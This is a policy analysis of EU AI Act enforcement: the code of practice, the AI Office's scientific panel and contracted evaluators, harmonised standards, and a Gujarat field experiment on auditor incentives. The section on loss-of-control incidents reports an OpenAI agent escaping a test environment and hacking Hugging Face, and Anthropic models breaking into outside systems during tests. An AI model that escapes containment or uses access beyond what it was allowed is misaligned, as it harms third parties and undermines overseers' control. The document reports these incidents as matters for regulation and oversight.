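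Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". He found them less simple than the title suggests. Companies are legally required to reply. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second request, and failure to answer that one can lead to a fine.

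The question about evaluator access may prove the most useful. An evaluator can do little alone if a developer gives it a poor connection and too little time. The AI Office can now ask the developer to explain, and can penalise a false answer. The office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about loss-of-control incidents.

### Did industry shape the code?

Critics object that the drafting favoured the companies the code was meant to restrain. Providers had privileged access to the chairs, and the performance indicators disappeared. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Virkkunen as saying that AI stakeholders helped to design the code and that it was "aligned with their needs". The chairs also promised not to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees, so outsiders cannot easily establish which changes the companies obtained.

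Defenders can reply that the Act lets providers take part in the drafting and gives everyone else a supporting role. Only providers can sign the code, and they know most about how their models work. The chairs did not need consensus and adopted some rules that many participants had rejected. Leading members of the European Parliament judged that the code had kept its core protections despite intense lobbying.

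The final text partly supports the defenders, since companies writing their own code would hardly have promised outsiders free access to a model version with few safeguards, or limited how long a company can delay the release of unfavourable findings. Industry influence is more plausible in the decisions the code leaves to each provider, above all how much risk is acceptable. Secrecy until 2030 is still hard to justify for a text that public officials use to judge compliance with a law.

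### Does it exceed the Act?

Meta makes the opposite complaint, that the code goes beyond the Act, and the Act's wording gives it some support. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models, but it does not expressly require them to hire outside evaluators, and it does not set how soon those evaluators may publish. The code adds rules on both. The official answer is that signing is voluntary and that companies can comply with the Act in other ways.

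The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code. A company that rejected a rule as excessive may then have to explain why it does not follow that rule, so in practice the code becomes the starting point even for companies that have not signed it.

Even so, Meta's complaint does not show that the code is unlawful or unreasonable. The Act requires testing that reflects the state of the art, and somebody has to decide what that means. Without a code, the Commission would decide it alone or case by case, which would hardly give companies more certainty. A company that does not sign can also still argue that a different method controls the same risk equally well.

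The more serious weakness is that both signatories and non-signatories mostly report on themselves. In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argue that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the groups want the EU to become able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Outside evaluators can do some of this checking, but under the code the provider selects them.

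### How much is orchestration and how much is command?

The AI Office orchestrated the drafting of the code. It lacked the expertise to write the text alone, so it recruited experts who shared its aim and were free to refuse. It offered them a role in shaping how the law would be applied, then officially endorsed their work. It had more control than an orchestrator usually has, since it chose the chairs, bound them to secrecy and could have declared their text inadequate. But it could not dictate what they wrote, and with a legal deadline nine months away, it could not easily replace them.

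The Commission's relationship with providers rests on binding law. A British or American developer that refuses a voluntary test breaks no law, but a provider that refuses to sign the European code must still satisfy Article 55. During the first year, companies signed in the shadow of hierarchy, knowing that enforcement would follow. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026, and providers can now choose only how to comply.

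Under the code, signatories must engage evaluators but can choose them themselves, and the AI Office neither commands nor supports those evaluators. This arrangement depends on the AI Office's ability to recognise a weak evaluation. Its powers from August 2026 allow it to demand better evidence, but they do not provide the technical staff that the chairs said it lacked.

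## The EU scientific panel and the AI Office's hired evaluators

The AI Office has wide powers over model providers but too few specialists of its own to use those powers well. It therefore draws on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who advise it and can send it formal warnings, and on contractors, who build tests for it.

### The office's own staff

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July 2026, days before its powers took effect. Three days later, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Both figures may describe the same team. If they don't, the total would be 74, still below the 100 that the chairs of the code's safety chapter had asked for.

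Some of the AI Office's most important posts stayed empty for a long time. The office dates from June 2024, but its AI safety unit had no head until Matthieu Delescluse was appointed in December 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. Kroet reported in May 2025 that the office also had no lead scientific adviser, whose job is to ensure scientific rigour in all its work on general-purpose models, especially in testing them. That post was still vacant in December 2025. It has since gone to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying and controlling autonomous systems, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

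### Who sits on the panel

Article 68 of the AI Act created the scientific panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. Applications closed in September 2025, but the European Commission did not appoint the 60 members until June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel therefore began work only two months before enforcement started.

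Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas listed in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). These areas include model testing, hacking, protecting models against theft and measuring computing power. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. According to the Commission's published list, 49 of the 60 members are. The other 11 include Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Most members work in academia. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

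Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. The Commission reimburses their travel but pays them no salary. It pays them only for leading a task as rapporteur or contributing to one, and only if the AI Office requested the work. Members who draft a warning on their own initiative are therefore unpaid. This is odd, because an unrequested warning is something the office cannot order from a consultant.

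During their term, panel members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Applicants had to declare their jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years, along with current investments and any relevant interests of close family. A past job at a developer does not disqualify an applicant. The Commission publishes the members' declarations and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

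### A qualified alert, step by step

The panel's main formal power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model. Article 90 of the Act provides for it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) summarises the grounds. Together with the implementing regulation, they produce this procedure:

1. **Grounds.** The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The panel could use the second ground against a powerful model whose provider has not declared it.
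2. **Drafting.** Members can start at any time without a request from the office. The alert must give the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.
3. **Vote.** A simple majority of all members must approve the alert, which means 31 of the 60.
4. **Deadline.** The office has two weeks to decide what to do. It may first ask for more information, in which case the two weeks run only once the panel has supplied it.
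5. **Decision.** The office either closes the alert or uses its powers to demand information, evaluate the model or require changes. Before it uses them, it must inform the AI Board. Three panel members then advise on the measures.

An alert can also lead the Commission to classify the model as one with systemic risk, which brings the heavier duties of Article 55.

The office must consider an alert but does not have to act on it. The regulation requires reasons when the office refuses the panel's request for company documents, but not when it closes an alert. It also does not expressly require anyone to publish alerts. The office could therefore close an alert that 31 scientists had voted for without publicly explaining why.

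There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work since October and mentions no alert. A confidential alert is possible but unlikely, since the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects that week.

The AI Office can use its powers without an alert, as it did in August when it sent its first requests for information. An alert adds a deadline, which would matter most if the office had overlooked a risk or was reluctant to confront a company.

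### What the panel is allowed to see

A good warning about an unreleased model would probably depend on documents that only the developer has. The panel cannot demand them itself. Article 91(3) of the Act lets the panel ask the Commission to request them, but the implementing regulation makes this difficult.

Only a rapporteur, whom the Commission appoints, can request documents, and at least 20 of the panel's 60 members must authorise the request. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is justified, taking trade secrets into account. Members who begin an alert on their own initiative may have no rapporteur, in which case they cannot request documents.

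If the office agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may read what the company sends, and only for a limited time. An alert based on those documents would still need 31 votes, so at least 28 members would have to rely on their colleagues' account of them. There are good reasons to restrict access to confidential files, but the rules could at least let the three readers prepare a summary for everyone who votes.

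The panel can more easily gather evidence that is not confidential. If three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outsiders, and the hearing's conclusions must be public. Members can also draw on published research and on their own tests of released models. These sources could support an alert about a model already in use, but they would seldom reveal a problem that a developer had not disclosed.

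### Buying tests and testers

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts from the panel or elsewhere to do this on its behalf, and they must meet the same condition of independence from providers as panel members. If it picks a panel member, it must check whether the job would affect that person's impartiality in their current work for the panel. If it would, someone else takes over the panel work.

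The right to evaluate a model is of little use without good tests, and the office had few of its own. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported that the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical help in spring 2025. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, an online post urging AI safety organisations to bid, gives the sums for the first five of the six contracts, or "lots". The sum for the sixth is the remainder of the €9.08 million total.

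| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Offensive hacking | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software and cloud support for testing AI agents | About €1.1 million |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes similar work for the first five lots. The contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to write scenarios of how harm could happen and to set risk thresholds. They adapt public tests and build new ones that only the Commission will have. They also carry out red-teaming and uplift studies when the office needs them, and brief it regularly on new models and incidents.

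The thresholds may prove as useful as the tests, because the code of practice leaves each provider to set its own. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office is therefore enforcing rules that depend on definitions it has little power over. A provider decides what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and it does not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. With thresholds of its own, the office could also ask a provider with a higher limit to explain it.

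A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the first lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the work will take three years. The other members are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the fourth lot.

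The programme is modest. If the other contracts also last three years, the whole tender comes to about €3 million a year, while the British institute has £66 million. The money should still buy a decent set of tests, because the contractors already know the field, but it won't pay for the permanent staff needed to choose between tests, notice when one is out of date and defend the results to a company's lawyers.

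### The loss-of-control incidents

The panel's first real work came from two incidents in summer 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. According to a report carried by Euronext, an EU official said at the end of July that both companies had informed the Commission before the news became public, but left open whether the Commission would follow up formally.

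Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The same report raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. This matters because a developer could do serious harm with a model it has never sold.

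At a special meeting with Commissioner Virkkunen on 9 October, the panel discussed the incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Virkkunen told the members about the requests for information the office had already sent to the providers of the most advanced models. Among other things, the office asked whether the providers ran their models in environments the models could not escape, according to The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

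After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to report:

- every instance in which a model had breached containment;
- whether any of these had affected the EU;
- what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security.

Uuk reported in November that the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

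The first question is the best because it concerns incidents that the companies may never have made public. The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel. The Commission's staff could probably have thought of some of them, so this work is too little evidence to judge how much the experts add.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office described its enforcement work, told members where it needed scientific advice and invited them to suggest topics. Members then discussed the scope of their first projects, on evaluation methods and on the same five kinds of risk as the tender. They were still at the planning stage nearly six months after their appointment. A new body needs time to organise itself, but frontier companies can release several models in that period.

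### Can the panel act on its own?

The panel can issue an alert without the office's permission, and its members may not take instructions from anyone. It depends on the office for almost everything else. The office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure and manages the panel's conflicts of interest. The Commission decides who leads each task the office requests and whether the panel sees any company documents.

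Much of this dependence is routine administration, since the panel's 60 members have other jobs and could not easily run a secure document system themselves. But the dependence makes the panel much better at answering the office's questions than at finding what the office has missed. In the summer, the companies went to the Commission first, and panel members who were not told had to wait until the news was public.

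The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts co-chaired by Bengio, shows what a more independent body can do. It released its assessment of the Hugging Face incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September, 18 days before the EU panel's special meeting. The UN panel concluded that OpenAI's incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The UN panel has no power over any company, but the EU panel has access to a regulator that does. The EU panel's rules do not prevent it from combining that access with public analysis of this kind.

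Orchestration theory does not quite fit the panel. The Commission created it, selects its members and can dismiss them in certain circumstances, which resembles delegation. But the members joined voluntarily and mostly work without pay, so the AI Office has to rely mainly on their interest in the subject. If it ignores their advice or withholds information, the best of them can stop making an effort. Hiring the contractors is plain delegation, because the Commission specifies their work and pays for it.

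### Experts without ties to developers

Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned at a developer or by working with one. Miles Brundage, a panel member, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which needs developers' permission to test their models before release. The rule against contracts applies to members personally, so it doesn't clearly cover a contract between a developer and a member's employer. However, the declaration form asks about support for the member's research organisation.

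Developers can also help an evaluator without hiring it. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI when it investigated the OpenAI incident, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission was right to accept some ties and disclose them rather than exclude everyone with such a background. Exclusion would have left a panel that knew frontier models mainly from publications, and the companies could easily have dismissed its advice. The panel has 60 members, most of them academics, so a few with ties to developers cannot decide a vote on an alert by themselves. They could have far more influence on a task that only three people carry out. The Commission must consider conflicts of interest when it chooses those three, and it should publish their names so that outsiders can check.

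People in this small field also have ties that are not financial. According to the University of Cambridge, five of the panel's members, including its chair, are current or former members of one of the university's research centres. Bengio and Matthias Samwald helped write the safety chapter of the code and may now advise on whether companies follow it. SecureBio (2026) says its EU work is its second major government contract for biological tests, after one from the American testing centre. If the same few people write the rules, design the tests and review the results, they may all overlook the same problem, even if they are honest.

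The panel's conflict-of-interest rules deal mainly with ties to AI providers and much less with ties to the AI Office. Adam Gleave sits on the panel while FAR.AI, which he co-founded, works for the office under contract. Abate, the office's lead scientific adviser, was still on the published list of members in November 2026. Both have useful knowledge, but neither is well placed to vote on an alert that would show the office had missed something. The simplest remedy would be for members who work for the office, or whose organisations do, to abstain whenever the panel judges the office's work.

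## European technical standards for high-risk AI

The code of practice, the scientific panel and the AI Office's contractors deal with general-purpose models. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, whose failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams, rates borrowers or supports robot-assisted surgery. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and run a quality management system, among other duties. The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the technical detail to private standards bodies.

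### How a private document gains legal force

The EU has regulated many products in this way since 1985. The "New Approach" of that year limited directives to basic requirements and left the technical rules to European standards bodies (Kutscher, *The EU AI Act*, 2025). Legislators no longer had to agree on the details of every product, and engineers could update a standard without a new law.

CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, are responsible for the European standards on AI. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. A European standard written at the Commission's request is a harmonised standard, but it has no special legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Article 40 of the Act then gives a provider that follows the standard a presumption of conformity, which means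 authorities must assume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider may use another method but must prove that it meets those requirements.

### One standard from request to citation

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to get this far. The Commission requested it in May 2023 as part of a larger set, more than a year before the Act became law. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had assessed ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI that might have made a new one unnecessary. It said the standard was unsuitable because its purpose and idea of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's.

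A working group of JTC 21 therefore wrote a new text. In its draft, reproduced in part in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), quality means compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. The draft has sections on responsibilities within the company, staff competence, testing, changes to the AI system, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. A company can add these procedures to an existing quality system, such as one for medical devices.

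The draft then went to public enquiry, in which national standards bodies circulate it for comment and vote on it. The enquiry opened on 30 October 2025 and closed on 27 December according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, or on 22 January according to Lumenova AI (2025), a software company. The committee then revised the text, and a final vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation to 14 October. The whole process took almost three and a half years.

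According to Lumenova AI, EN 18286 supports a presumption of conformity only for the main paragraph on quality management and one sentence on technical documentation. A company that sells recruitment software and fully follows the standard still has to show by other means that the software is accurate and its data are suitable. JTC 21 is writing further standards on such matters.

### Missed deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

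The Commission originally wanted the whole set of standards by April 2025. In June 2025 it updated its request and extended the deadline to August, but the standards bodies missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then, EN 18286 was still the only standard the Commission had cited. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, for which the code of practice serves as a stopgap.

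The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the details of what companies had to do were unfinished. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards, or a substitute for them, were available. If that took too long, they would have begun on a fixed date anyway.

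Parliament and the member states dropped the link to the standards and kept the final dates. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives them as:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) reports that the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old start date.

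Companies can plan more easily around fixed dates, and a company on the committee cannot postpone its own duties by working slowly. But people whom these systems reject or misjudge must wait until those dates for the duties to apply, even if the standards are ready early.

### Why the drafting was slow

The committee started from a request that predated the final law, and it had to write requirements that an outsider could check. The Commission's criteria for citation include clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and tests that give the same result when repeated. These criteria are hard to meet for recruitment software, whose errors depend on who applies and on how the employer uses the scores.

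In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft standard. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The officials found these basic faults late, even though the Commission had been attending the committee's meetings throughout.

Large groups are also slow to agree. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported around 200 participants from 22 European countries at the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen.

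CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the two organisations had adopted by then. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, to make the standards available by the end of 2026. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the national bodies would skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version.

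Skipping the final vote saves time but makes the enquiry much less useful. The enquiry is outsiders' main opportunity to object to a draft, and a valid objection would then not change the version that first takes legal effect. EN 18286 had a final vote, but later standards may not.

### Who sits on the committee

National standards bodies appoint most of the experts. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, who may advise but do not vote or write the text. Four EU-funded organisations represent small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups. Some have real influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly follows the work without close involvement.

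Taking part in standard-setting is expensive because the work lasts for years. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, including AI. A large technology company can easily pay several employees to attend every meeting. People who might lose a job or a loan because of a high-risk system have no seat and depend on organisations such as ETUC to speak for them.

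The balance of the membership is in dispute. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

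The two counts may differ partly because an independent consultant could be counted in either category. Outsiders cannot resolve the difference, since the questionnaire's results are on a closed platform and the membership list there shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission has no official figures.

### What EU law allows

The oldest legal limit on delegation is the Meroni doctrine, which the Court of Justice set out in 1958. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let private bodies run a scheme that charged steel companies to subsidise imported scrap, and Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill. The Court ruled that a European authority may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise, and not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

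Harmonised standards fit the doctrine if they only fill in technical details and the Commission checks the result, but they fit it badly if a committee decides how much risk to the public is acceptable. Kutscher notes that the EU has continued to rely on standards even though critics have long questioned whether it may outsource law-making to private organisations.

In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard formed part of EU law, even though a private body had written it. The Court relied on the Commission's control over the standardisation process, including "detailed monitoring" of the drafting. The case came from a building dispute in Ireland and partly concerned a harmonised standard for crushed stone. James Elliott Construction had used a supplier's stone under a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked.

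The Commission accepts that it must request the standards, monitor the work and assess the outcome, but says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and meets the legal requirements. This distinction works only if the technical content contains no policy choices. If it does contain such choices, nobody with public authority will have made them unless the Commission treats them as legal questions.

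### Access to the text and to the drafting

If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them without paying. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for several standards, including some on toy safety, but the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission has now cited EN 18286, so anyone who requests it from the Commission should be able to get it.

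The drafting is still largely closed. The German standards body DIN (2026) charges at least €149.80 even for the draft of EN 18286. The Commission argues that the judgment does not cover drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. But the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out that the Court did not decide whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

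The commercial argument is reasonable for a draft, which resembles the finished standard that standards bodies sell, but weak for a list of experts and their employers, because nobody would buy that list instead of the standard.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the whole process in July 2025. In a decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration. It accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

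### Should engineers settle questions of fundamental rights?

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) objects that companies are writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors, including rules meant to prevent violations of fundamental rights. The Commission replies that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes specialist knowledge, much of it held by industry. It also rejects applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to standard-setting, because they would exclude every company that provides AI systems. Companies are also the main users of the standards, so a standard they could not apply would be of little use.

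This is a good argument for including companies in standard-setting, but it does not show that they should decide every question. Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Engineers know how to measure the gap and how many test cases a reliable result needs, but they have no special knowledge of how large a gap the law should tolerate.

The draft of EN 18286 shows how easily technical and political questions mix, since whether to consult the people a system affects is much more a political choice than a technical one. The draft requires companies to address risks to fundamental rights, but puts the procedures for consulting people about those rights in an annex marked "informative", which in a standard means guidance. A company could therefore meet the draft's requirements without following those procedures.

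It would be better if the Commission or the legislators set the limits and the committee worked out how to test them. They would have to set limits for each use separately, since no single error rate suits both exam scoring and surgery, and that would take time. At present the main political check comes only after the Commission has cited a standard. Parliament or a member state can then formally object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

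### Common specifications as a fallback

The Commission does not have to wait for the standards bodies indefinitely. Article 41 of the Act allows it to adopt common specifications, technical rules of its own that also give a presumption of conformity. It may do so if no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time and the standards bodies have:

- refused the request;
- missed the deadline;
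- delivered standards that do not deal adequately with fundamental rights; or
- delivered standards that do not match the request.

The standards bodies had missed two deadlines by August 2025. Yet six months later the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

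The Commission's reluctance to write its own standards is understandable. A dozen officials can find the faults in a draft, but writing a full set of replacements takes more people and much of the expertise for which the Commission turned to JTC 21. The competence-control trade-off is severe here because the committee has no obvious substitute. The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard, but doing so lengthens the delay.

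The fallback therefore gave the Commission little leverage. Companies on the committee had their own reason to hurry while the duties were due in August 2026, because without finished standards they would have had to comply with less legal certainty. The postponement removed much of that pressure. There is no public evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, but the standards bodies have now seen lawmakers postpone the duties when standards were late.

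The Commission could make the threat credible by drafting specifications for one or two of the most delayed subjects while the committee continues its work. If the committee finished first, the Commission would lose some staff time but would be better prepared to judge the result. The Commission has also proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standards (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*), but Parliament and the member states may not agree on it in time to help with these standards. If the committee misses its end-of-2026 target, the Commission will have less than a year to produce a substitute before the first high-risk duties apply, and companies will need part of that year to adapt their systems.

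## Auditors paid by those they audit: the Gujarat experiment and credit ratings

Under the EU's code of practice, AI developers select the outside evaluators who assess their models. American manufacturers likewise choose and pay the laboratories that certify their electrical goods. An examiner who depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this incentive matters comes from western India, where economists compared the factory emissions that auditors reported with the actual emissions.

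### How plants bought their audits

The High Court of Gujarat introduced India's first system of third-party environmental audits in 1996, after government inspections had failed to control industrial pollution. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit an audit each year. The plants in the later experiment hired private audit firms, which visited three times a year, sampled wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

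The court had tried to prevent collusion. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards achieved little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The board trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

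### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the board and studied all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
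3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fund paid for accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The experiment covered the 2009 and 2010 audits. Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system without warning the plants' auditors beforehand.

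### Effects on reports and on pollution

Under the old system, the re-checks found 56% of readings within the legal limits, and auditors falsely reported a further 29% as within them. Their figures for particles in chimney smoke were especially suspicious. They reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that makes a plant look legal without attracting attention, and only 7% above the limit. The re-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

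The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where the central fund paid them, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the average effect is uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate,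 although the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Honest audits changed the behavior of the dirtiest plants because they had the most to fear from the board. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

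Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They could not test its four parts separately. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution once the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But all auditors under the new system got the bonus at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the whole package.

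### What honesty costs an auditor

The old safeguards failed because auditors could lose money by reporting honestly. Suppose a client is worth $500,000 to an auditor, and an honest but unfavourable report has a 40% chance of losing that client. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor an expected $200,000 (0.4 × $500,000).

Suppose also that a regulator re-checks 20% of reports and always recognises a false one. The expected cost of lying is then 0.2 times the penalty, so the penalty must exceed $1 million ($200,000 ÷ 0.2) to deter lying, which is twice what the client is worth. A small evaluator may not have $1 million, and striking it off hurts it only to the extent that it values its future business.

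More frequent re-checks reduce the necessary penalty, but central assignment and payment reduce it much more. If a public body chooses the auditor and pays the same fee whatever the auditor finds, an unfavourable report no longer puts the $500,000 at risk, so in principle any penalty is enough to keep the auditor honest.

An auditor can still save money by doing the work badly. If a careful audit costs $50,000 more than a careless one, 20% of audits are re-checked, and a re-check always exposes carelessness, the penalty must exceed $50,000 ÷ 0.2, or $250,000, to make carelessness unprofitable.

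| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest, careful report | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays; 20% re-checks | $200,000 | $1 million |
| The client chooses and pays; 50% re-checks | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| A public body assigns and pays; 20% re-checks | $0 | $0 |
| The same, but careful work costs $50,000 extra | $50,000 | $250,000 |

Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper measurement cost an auditor in Gujarat about 26,000 rupees more than the old practice, while average pay rose by only 21,000. An auditor who thought only of that year's income could often have made more money by taking the raise and inventing the readings. The re-checks made this risky, even though in the first year the researchers had announced no punishment for inaccuracy.

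The parts of the system also depend on each other. A central fund does little good if clients still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency will still bring in work. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for proper tests, and a higher fee without re-checks leaves room for bribery. In AI, the fund would also have to cover computing costs, since an evaluator that relies on a developer's free credits, as METR did at OpenAI, could lose them if its findings displease the developer.

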